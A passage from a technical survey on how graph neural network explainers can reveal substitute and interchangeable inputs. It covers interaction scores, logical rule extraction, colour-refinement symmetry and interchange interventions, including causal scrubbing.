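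Taking absolute values discards the sign that identifies substitutes. In the running example, the interaction is −1/2 for a and b and +1/2 for a and c, so each pair adds 1/2 to the total. The method may keep both substitutes because their interaction adds to the total, but the user sees only a subgraph, which doesn't identify them as substitutes.

On the citation network Cora, removing GISExplainer's subgraphs lowered a graph convolutional network's confidence by 18.2 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the next-best method and 6.0 for GNNExplainer. The test covered 20 nodes. Explanations took an average of 3,154 seconds on Cora and 6,420 seconds on PubMed, even though the method skips disconnected groups of edges. In the worst case, the amount of computation doubles with each additional edge in the subgraph.

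Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, turns interactions into a label for each feature instead. The method was designed for tabular data, not graphs. It compares the actual input with reference inputs from the dataset and measures three effects:

- the standalone effect of adding the feature to a reference input
- the in-context effect of having the feature in the actual input
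- the effect of all the other features without it

A feature counts as "redundant" if its effect is weaker in context and the other features reproduce at least half of the lost effect. It counts as "gated" if the other features switch its effect off without replacing it. The remaining labels are "inactive", "standalone", "amplified" and "reversed".

Oh's argument for these labels is that interaction values confuse redundancy with gating. Suppose two features each exceed a threshold half of the time. If both exceed it and the rule is OR, the interaction is −0.25. If only the first exceeds it and the rule is AND, the interaction is also −0.25, although the second feature blocks the first instead of replacing it. (Both values measure the positive class. Measuring the predicted class would change the second to +0.25, which a user might mistake for complements.)

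In tests on three types of trained model, a rule based on interaction values alone never identified redundancy or gating correctly. Oh's labels were right for 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, but similar rules applied to Shapley interactions and the combined score of the other features did about as well. The improvement therefore comes from checking whether the rest of the input can replace the feature, and other interaction methods could add the same check.

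In the running example, the label of edge a depends on the reference. If the reference is a graph with no edges, a has no effect there because c is missing, and no effect in the actual graph because b is present, so it is labeled "inactive", like an edge the GNN ignores. If each edge is present in half of the reference graphs, a has a standalone effect of 1/8 and an in-context effect of zero, and the other edges easily make up the difference, so a is labeled "redundant".

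The label does not identify b as the replacement. Oh finds partners in a second step, by computing interactions between pairs of features while keeping all other features at their actual values. To limit computation, the experiments tested only pairs among the 12 features with the strongest overall interactions.

### Rules that contain an OR

With interaction scores, the user must infer the rule, but some explainers output it directly. These rules usually describe how a GNN behaves across a whole class and are built from patterns such as "contains an NO2 group".

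In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues look for rules that describe when individual neurons in a GNN are active. They combine simple properties of a node, such as "is nitrogen" or "is next to carbon", using AND, OR and NOT, and search for the combination that best matches the nodes on which each neuron is active. If the best match were "is nitrogen or is oxygen", the user would learn that either element can activate the neuron. That alone would not show that either element is enough for the GNN's prediction, which also depends on other neurons.

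In a GNN trained on MUTAG, the team found neurons that respond to carbon rings and at least three that respond to NO2 groups in slightly different ways. These three neurons may be redundant with one another, but that doesn't mean the molecule contains a substitute for the NO2 group, because deleting the group would affect all three.

The user chooses the simple properties, so a rule can include only patterns that those properties cover. *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes this reliance on predefined concepts as a limitation of earlier global methods.

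GLGExplainer runs an explainer on individual predictions for many graphs, then summarises the resulting subgraphs in short logical formulas. This can recover an OR that no single explanation shows. For example, if some molecules contain only NH2 and others only NO2, their explanations contain different groups, and the formula can join them with an OR. However, the explainer's mistakes carry over into the formula.

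*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues) avoids this dependence. It uses Shapley values to find subgraph patterns that distinguish the classes, then fits a Boolean formula over those patterns to the GNN's predictions. Shapley values can't separate AND from OR, but that matters less here because they only help choose the patterns, and the formula can express the difference.

*LogicXGNN*, by Geng, Zhao and colleagues, objects that many rule-based explainers measure how well a formula matches the GNN using abstract concepts, not the subgraphs that users see. The formula "concept 1 OR concept 2" might predict every label correctly, but if the subgraph shown for concept 1 is a poor example of it, the user would see the wrong substitutes. LogicXGNN instead builds its rules from patterns that follow the GNN's message passing, and tests them with a fidelity score tied to the data.

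According to Paper Notes' *LogicXGNN*, a summary of the paper, decision trees determine the structure of the rules, which take the form of an OR between several ANDs. In that form, the running example becomes

(a AND c) OR (b AND c).

Each part in brackets is one of the minimal sufficient sets, so this rule contains the same information as a complete list. But a decision tree might arrive at a less clear version. If it checks c first, then a, and checks b only when a is missing, its branches give

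(a AND c) OR (b AND c AND NOT a).

The two formulas always give the same result, but the second seems to require a to be absent. A user could mistake b for a special case rather than an equal alternative to a.

If a and b always occur together in the training graphs, the data cannot determine the rule for either the tree or the GNN, and the tree may not include b at all.

Some rules use counts to avoid long lists of substitutes. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a symbolic model that counts how often each local pattern occurs in a graph. Its rules combine conditions on these counts, such as "at least two". If four nodes match a pattern and any two are enough, that one condition replaces six minimal sufficient sets. For node labels, the model joins local patterns with an OR. These rules are the model itself, so they hold for every prediction it makes, but they don't explain an already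 trained GNN.

### Eight wrong motifs for one class

Rules can also reveal alternatives unrelated to the intended task. *GNNInterpreter* shows this with a GNN that recognised motifs in synthetic graphs with a test accuracy of 0.9964.

The method generates a graph that the GNN assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. It uses gradient ascent on the class score to learn a probability for each possible edge and a distribution over node features. The objective also rewards graphs whose internal representation is similar to the class average, which discourages unrealistic results.

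One class consisted of graphs containing House-X, a motif with coloured nodes. GNNInterpreter produced a graph that did not match the motif, but the GNN assigned it to the class with a probability of 1. From this graph, the researchers guessed that the GNN was checking a looser rule about the colours and numbers of each node's neighbours. They found nine motifs that fit this rule, including the true one, and attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs.

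| Attached motif | Graphs classified as House-X | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True House-X | 4,990 | 99.8% |
| Most accepted wrong motif | 4,403 | 88% |
| Least accepted wrong motif | 2,749 | 55% |

The GNN accepted all eight wrong motifs in more than half of the graphs. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this, because the test graphs gave the GNN few opportunities to confuse these motifs with House-X. Explaining a correct prediction would not reveal it either, because the graph being explained contains the true motif and may contain none of the wrong ones.

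Substitutes such as a and b are both present in the graph, so deleting inputs can expose them. The eight motifs are instead patterns that someone could insert in place of the true one. Finding them required a guess about the rule and a new set of graphs.

The researchers inferred the other motifs in the list of alternatives by hand. GNNInterpreter treats edges as independent, so its edge probabilities cannot represent "either this motif or that one". The graphs it generates may also contain more evidence than the prediction requires. For mutagenic molecules, its displayed graph had five NO2 groups. XGNN, an earlier method with the same aim, produced a graph with one, and the GNN gave XGNN's graphs an average probability of 0.986 for that class.

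### From a class to one prediction

A rule that describes a class may be wrong about a particular graph. For the least accepted wrong motif, the rule "The GNN accepts this motif as House-X" was true for 2,749 of the 5,000 base graphs. Whether the motif could replace the true one depended on the rest of the graph, which the rule did not include.

The rule may also join patterns that never occur together. For example, a rule that NH2 or NO2 makes a molecule mutagenic may be based on molecules that contain only one of the two, and the GNN may respond differently to a molecule that contains both. If a molecule contains only NO2, the rule suggests that NH2 would have been enough in its place, but the molecule has no pair of substitutes to delete.

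To check the rule on a molecule with both groups, a user can delete each group separately and then both together. The rule makes this check practical because the user tests one plausible pair of groups instead of every pair of edges. As with other deletion tests, the results need caution because the edited molecules may fall outside the training distribution.

The check can also show that the rule gives the wrong reason. On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter generated a graph for the non-mutagenic class that had no special pattern, yet the GNN assigned it to that class with probability 1. The researchers suspected that the GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" by default when it finds no evidence of the other class, and further experiments supported this. A rule for such a prediction might use ORs to join several patterns common in non-mutagenic molecules. Deleting all of them could leave the label unchanged,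 in which case none of them is a substitute for another.

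## How can interchangeability be derived from symmetry or tested by swapping?

Deleting inputs can identify substitutes, but finding swap-equivalent inputs, which can trade values without changing the output, requires other methods. Some inputs are swap-equivalent because of the graph's symmetry, and a short calculation finds these without running the GNN. Others are swap-equivalent only because of what the GNN has learned, and researchers look for these by copying internal values from one run of a model to another.

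### Colour refinement

Colour refinement groups together nodes that a GNN cannot tell apart. Each node starts with a colour representing its features. Each round gives it a new colour based on its old colour and the number of neighbours it has of each colour. Two nodes therefore get the same new colour only if they match on both.

The example is a row of five nodes, 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5, that all have the feature 1. The table shows each node's colour as a letter and, in brackets, its value in the earlier GNN, which adds the neighbours' values to the node's own.

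| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A (1) | A (1) | A (1) | A (1) | A (1) |
| After round 1 | B (2) | C (3) | C (3) | C (3) | B (2) |
| After round 2 | D (5) | E (8) | F (9) | E (8) | D (5) |

The first round separates the two end nodes from the rest, because they have one neighbour instead of two. The second separates node 3 from nodes 2 and 4, which each have an end node as a neighbour. Further rounds change the letters but not the groups.

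*Learning Graph Neural Networks using Exact Compression* (Bollen et al., 2023) extends a known theorem about colour refinement to graphs with repeated edges. If two nodes have the same colour after d rounds, every message-passing GNN with d layers gives them the same output. This holds for any weights, trained or not, because each layer computes a node's new representation from the same information that its new colour records.

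For every graph and every d, there is also some d-layer GNN that gives different outputs to any two nodes with different colours. Colour refinement therefore finds every equivalence that holds for all d-layer GNNs. A particular trained GNN may still give the same output to nodes with different colours.

### One node in place of several

Bollen and Van den Bussche use the colours to shrink a graph before training. They keep one node of each colour and adjust the edges so that this node sends as many messages as its whole group did. For a two-layer GNN on the row of five, they could keep nodes 1, 2 and 3. Node 3 used to receive messages from nodes 2 and 4, so it now receives node 2's message twice. Its value after two rounds is 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, as before. They also add up the training losses of the merged nodes and prove that every GNN with at most d layers then has the same loss on the small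 graph as on the original.

The doubled message is essential, because deleting node 4 without doubling anything lowers node 3's value from 9 to 5. A copy of node 2's message can therefore replace node 4's message. But the definition of substitutes requires the prediction to stay the same when node 4 is simply missing, and the replacement does not show whether it would.

For some GNNs, the aggregation method answers part of that question. Bollen and Van den Bussche describe a variant of colour refinement for GNNs that can count neighbours of the same colour only up to c. Max aggregation has c = 1, because repeating a value does not change the maximum. Suppose in the running example the messages along edges a and b are both (1, 0), the message along edge c is (0, 1), and the GNN takes the largest value in each position. It predicts "positive" if the result is (1, 1).

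| Edges present | Sum of messages | Maximum of messages |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| a and c, or b and c | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the GNN aggregates by taking the maximum, deleting a alone cannot change the output, however the GNN processes that maximum. Running the GNN once more with both a and b deleted then shows whether they are substitutes.

Real graphs vary widely in how much symmetry they contain. The next table shows how much exact compression shrank four graphs for a three-layer GNN when every node started with the same colour.

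| Graph | Nodes left | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in California | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Citations, with messages from citing to cited papers | 32.9% | 56.3% |
| Citations, with messages in both directions | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Products bought together on Amazon | 88.5% | 98.6% |

These are best cases, because real features can only split the groups further. In the citation network, every paper has its own list of 128 numbers, so every node starts with a different colour and nothing merges. For their training experiment, Bollen and Van den Bussche replaced each list with one of 40 predicted subject areas and passed messages from cited to citing papers. Compression then left 79.4% of the nodes, and accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.8%. The theorem does not rule out such a fall, because it concerns the loss of a given GNN, and training involves random choices.

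### Symmetric edges in an explanation

Nodes with equal colours have equal representations, but removing an edge at one may not have the same effect as removing an edge at another. Suppose a graph consists of a separate triangle and hexagon, with identical features everywhere. Every node has two neighbours, so all nine nodes keep the same colour through every round of colour refinement. Deleting an edge of the triangle leaves a three-node path, whose middle node is adjacent to both ends. A two-layer GNN can distinguish this from deleting an edge of the hexagon, which leaves a six-node path with no such node.

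Two inputs are swap-equivalent if some renumbering of the nodes exchanges them, keeps the target node in place and gives back the same graph, though this condition is stronger than swap-equivalence. Reversing the row of five nodes does this for edges 2–3 and 3–4 when node 3 is the target. Deleting 2–3 produces the mirror image of deleting 3–4, so every message-passing GNN gives node 3 the same output in both cases.

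A sparse explanation can still include one of these edges and omit the other. Suppose that the two-layer GNN labels node 3 positive if its value is at least 4, and that the explanation is limited to one edge.

- With only the edge 2–3, node 3 has the value 4.
- With only the edge 3–4, it also has the value 4.
- With neither, it has the value 1.

The size limit allows only one of two equally good explanations, and in GNNExplainer the random starting values can determine which one the user gets. A user who sees only the edge 2–3 may conclude that the left side of the row matters more. Here the user can find the other explanation without running the GNN, by applying the same renumbering to the first.

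As in the earlier examples, swap-equivalent inputs need not be substitutes. Deleting either one of these two edges from the full row leaves node 3 with the value 5, so the edges are substitutes at a threshold of 4 but both are necessary at a threshold of 9.

Some explainers can break a symmetry that the GNN preserves. PGExplainer scores an edge from the representations of its two end nodes, which it joins in the order of the nodes' numbers. Luong, Lopes Da Silva and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* and argue that renumbering the nodes could therefore change PGExplainer's performance drastically. In the row of five, the final values of nodes 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. PGExplainer represents the edge 2–3 as (8, 9) and the edge 3–4 as (9, 8), so it can give them different scores.

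Luong and colleagues instead use the larger and the smaller value in each dimension, which turns both edges into (9, 8). With longer representations, this loses some information about which values belong to the same node. For example, nodes with (1, 4) and (3, 2) give the same result as nodes with (1, 2) and (3, 4). Scoring each edge in both orders and averaging the scores would also remove the dependence on node order.

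### Putting one run's value into another

Symmetry cannot show that a GNN has learned to treat NH2 and NO2 alike, because the two groups contain different atoms and start with different colours. An interchange intervention can test for such learned equivalences by running a model on two inputs, copying an internal value from one run into the other, and checking the output.

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their sum at a particular place.

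| Run | Value at that place | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Input 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Input 1, 3, 5 with the value from 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 14 |

The last row is a prediction. If the real network outputs 14, this is evidence that the place holds the sum. If it outputs anything else, the network either stores the sum elsewhere or adds the numbers differently. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the prediction. It can be imperfect even if the network gives the right answer to every ordinary input.

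The hypothesis also implies that some inputs are interchangeable. Since 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are both 4, replacing the stored value from the input 1, 3, 5 with the one from 2, 2, 6 should leave the output at 9. Replacing any single number in one input with its counterpart from the other would change the sum, so we can find this equivalence only by testing the intermediate value.

In practice, it is hard to know where to look, because a hypothesised quantity could be at any place in a large network or spread over several, which gives an astronomical number of combinations to test. Stanford AI Lab narrows them down with attribution scores and with small models trained to read a quantity from the network's internal values. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this approach to search for matching places in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Even a successful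 search does not prove a match, since *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match only for the pairs of inputs tested.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, performs many such swaps at once. The tester writes down a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter and what each of them computes. Two inputs are equivalent for a part if the hypothesis assigns them the same result there. The algorithm then works back from the output and makes two kinds of replacement:

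- A part that matters receives its value from a random equivalent input.
- A part that does not matter receives its value from any random input.

If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform about as well as before. The loss in performance measures how wrong or incomplete the hypothesis is.

Redwood Research's main example contains an OR. One part of the model checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, another does the same for the second number, and a later part determines whether at least one check succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) differ in the second check, but both pass at least one. The later part therefore gives the same result for both, so the algorithm may swap that part's values between them.

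The running example shows how this can test a claim about substitutes. Suppose the dataset contains each of the eight combinations of a, b and c equally often, and the GNN processes a and b together in one part and c in another. The table shows how often the GNN still gives its original label after the replacements.

| Hypothesis | States of a and b treated as equivalent | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|
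| (a OR b) AND c | only a, only b, and both | 100% |
| a AND c | any two states with the same value of a | 88% |
| a AND b AND c | only a, only b, and neither | 83% |
| c alone | all four | 81% |

The third hypothesis fails because it lets the algorithm replace "only a" with "neither", which makes a positive prediction negative. The hypothesis "a AND c" fails only on graphs that contain c but not a, where it treats "only b" and "neither" as equivalent even though replacing either with the other changes the label. On the graph with all three edges, it always preserves the label, which is consistent with the earlier finding that {a, c} correctly explains that one prediction.

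Redwood Research tested the method on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, two hypotheses that each described part of its mechanism in detail recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, and a hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%. On this scale, 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. For a small language model that continues repeated text, a simple account of how it does this recovered 35%, and a revised account recovered 86%.

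The percentages are hard to interpret. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors admits to being confused about what they mean and not knowing whether an explanation with a middling score is mostly right or basically wrong.

### What a set of edges leaves untested

An explanation subgraph can also serve as a hypothesis for causal scrubbing, but it allows fewer tests. It implies that the edges outside it do not matter, so the algorithm may replace their messages freely. It does not specify what the selected edges contribute, so their messages have to stay as they are. With the explanation {a, c}, the algorithm can change b but not a, so it never tests whether b could replace a. An explanation containing the whole graph allows no replacements and always passes, just as it always gets a perfect fidelity score.

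*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the post by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, similarly argues that removing components is a suitable test for claims about which components matter, but not for claims about what information each one processes. The same limit applies to *MINAR* (2026), which takes methods for finding important connections inside a neural network and adapts them to GNNs. It scores each connection by estimating how much removing it would change the model's predictions. This can show that the GNN relies on a connection, but not which inputs could be exchanged without affecting it.

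### Backups that zeros conceal

Redwood Research prefers resampled values to zeros because a zero may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In its example, a model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and normally relies on M1 and M2. The model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. If M2 is set to zero, the model uses M3 instead and performs almost as well, which makes M2 look useless.

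For a numerical example, suppose M1 is unchanged and M2 and M3 each output +1 or −1 to indicate the correct label. The model follows M2 unless M2 outputs zero, in which case it follows M3. If both output zero, it guesses. The two labels are equally common.

| Accuracy after the change | M2 changed | M3 changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Resampled from a random input | 50% | 100% | 50% |

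Resampling shows that the model uses M2, because a wrong signal from M2 does not activate the backup. But resampling alone makes M3 look irrelevant. The row of zeros shows that M2 and M3 are substitutes, since the model needs only one of them. Finding both the part in use and its backup therefore requires both kinds of change.

The same applies to edges. A GNN's prediction can stay the same when an edge is deleted but change when the edge's message is replaced with one from another graph, which would show that the GNN was using the edge.

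### Limits of swapping tests

Causal scrubbing depends on the variety in the dataset. Suppose edges a and b are always both present or both absent. The hypotheses "(a OR b) AND c", "a AND b AND c" and "a AND c" then define the same groups of equivalent inputs, and all three preserve every label. Redwood Research acknowledges this problem for any features that always occur together. Deleting one of the two edges would distinguish the hypotheses, but only by running the GNN on a kind of graph that was not in its training data.

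If a hypothesis treats all inputs with some rare property as equivalent, and the dataset contains only one such input, the algorithm has nothing to exchange it with. The standard version also requires exact equality, so it will not exchange two inputs whose values on a continuous feature are merely close.

A false hypothesis can also pass the test. Suppose each input consists of two bits, the correct label is positive if they differ, and a poor model simply outputs the first bit. The model is right half of the time. The false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit allows the algorithm to replace the first bit at random. The model is still right half of the time after this replacement, so its average performance is unchanged. Comparing each output with the original would reveal the error, because half of the outputs change.

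Swapped values come from real inputs, but combining them with the rest of a run may create a state that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) addresses this problem for activation patching, the general name for replacing part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places activation patching and causal scrubbing within a single theory, so the concern is relevant to both.

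Computation can also grow quickly, because causal scrubbing follows every path that the hypothesis includes from the output back to the input. In a three-layer GNN where every node has ten neighbours and also uses its own value, 11³ = 1,331 paths lead to one prediction.

### Interchange interventions in GNNs

Researchers have used interchange interventions to train GNNs. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) starts with a causal model that represents expert knowledge. During training, it changes internal values in the GNN and penalises the GNN if its output differs from the causal model's output under the corresponding change.

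*Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (2024) uses the same idea to train a GNN on patterns that are rare in the data. Its example is the word "but", which occurs in only 5% of tweets sampled from one dataset. Swapping internal values gives the GNN more training on the pattern than the original graphs would. If such a GNN later passes a swapping test, this shows the training worked, but not that an ordinary GNN would have learned the same equivalence.

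No published work appears to apply causal scrubbing to a GNN or compare its results with GNNExplainer's. One obstacle is that nodes in different graphs have no fixed correspondence. To copy the representation of a nitrogen atom from one molecule into another, the tester must choose which atom receives it. Copying the representation of the whole graph avoids this choice but is uninformative, because the GNN then gives the first molecule's prediction.

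Using edited copies of the same graph would avoid the problem. In the running example, the tester could run the GNN once without a and once without b, then swap one node's representations between the two runs after a given layer. If the outputs stay the same whichever node is swapped, the GNN no longer distinguishes a from b at that layer in a way that affects the prediction. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the two edges become interchangeable.
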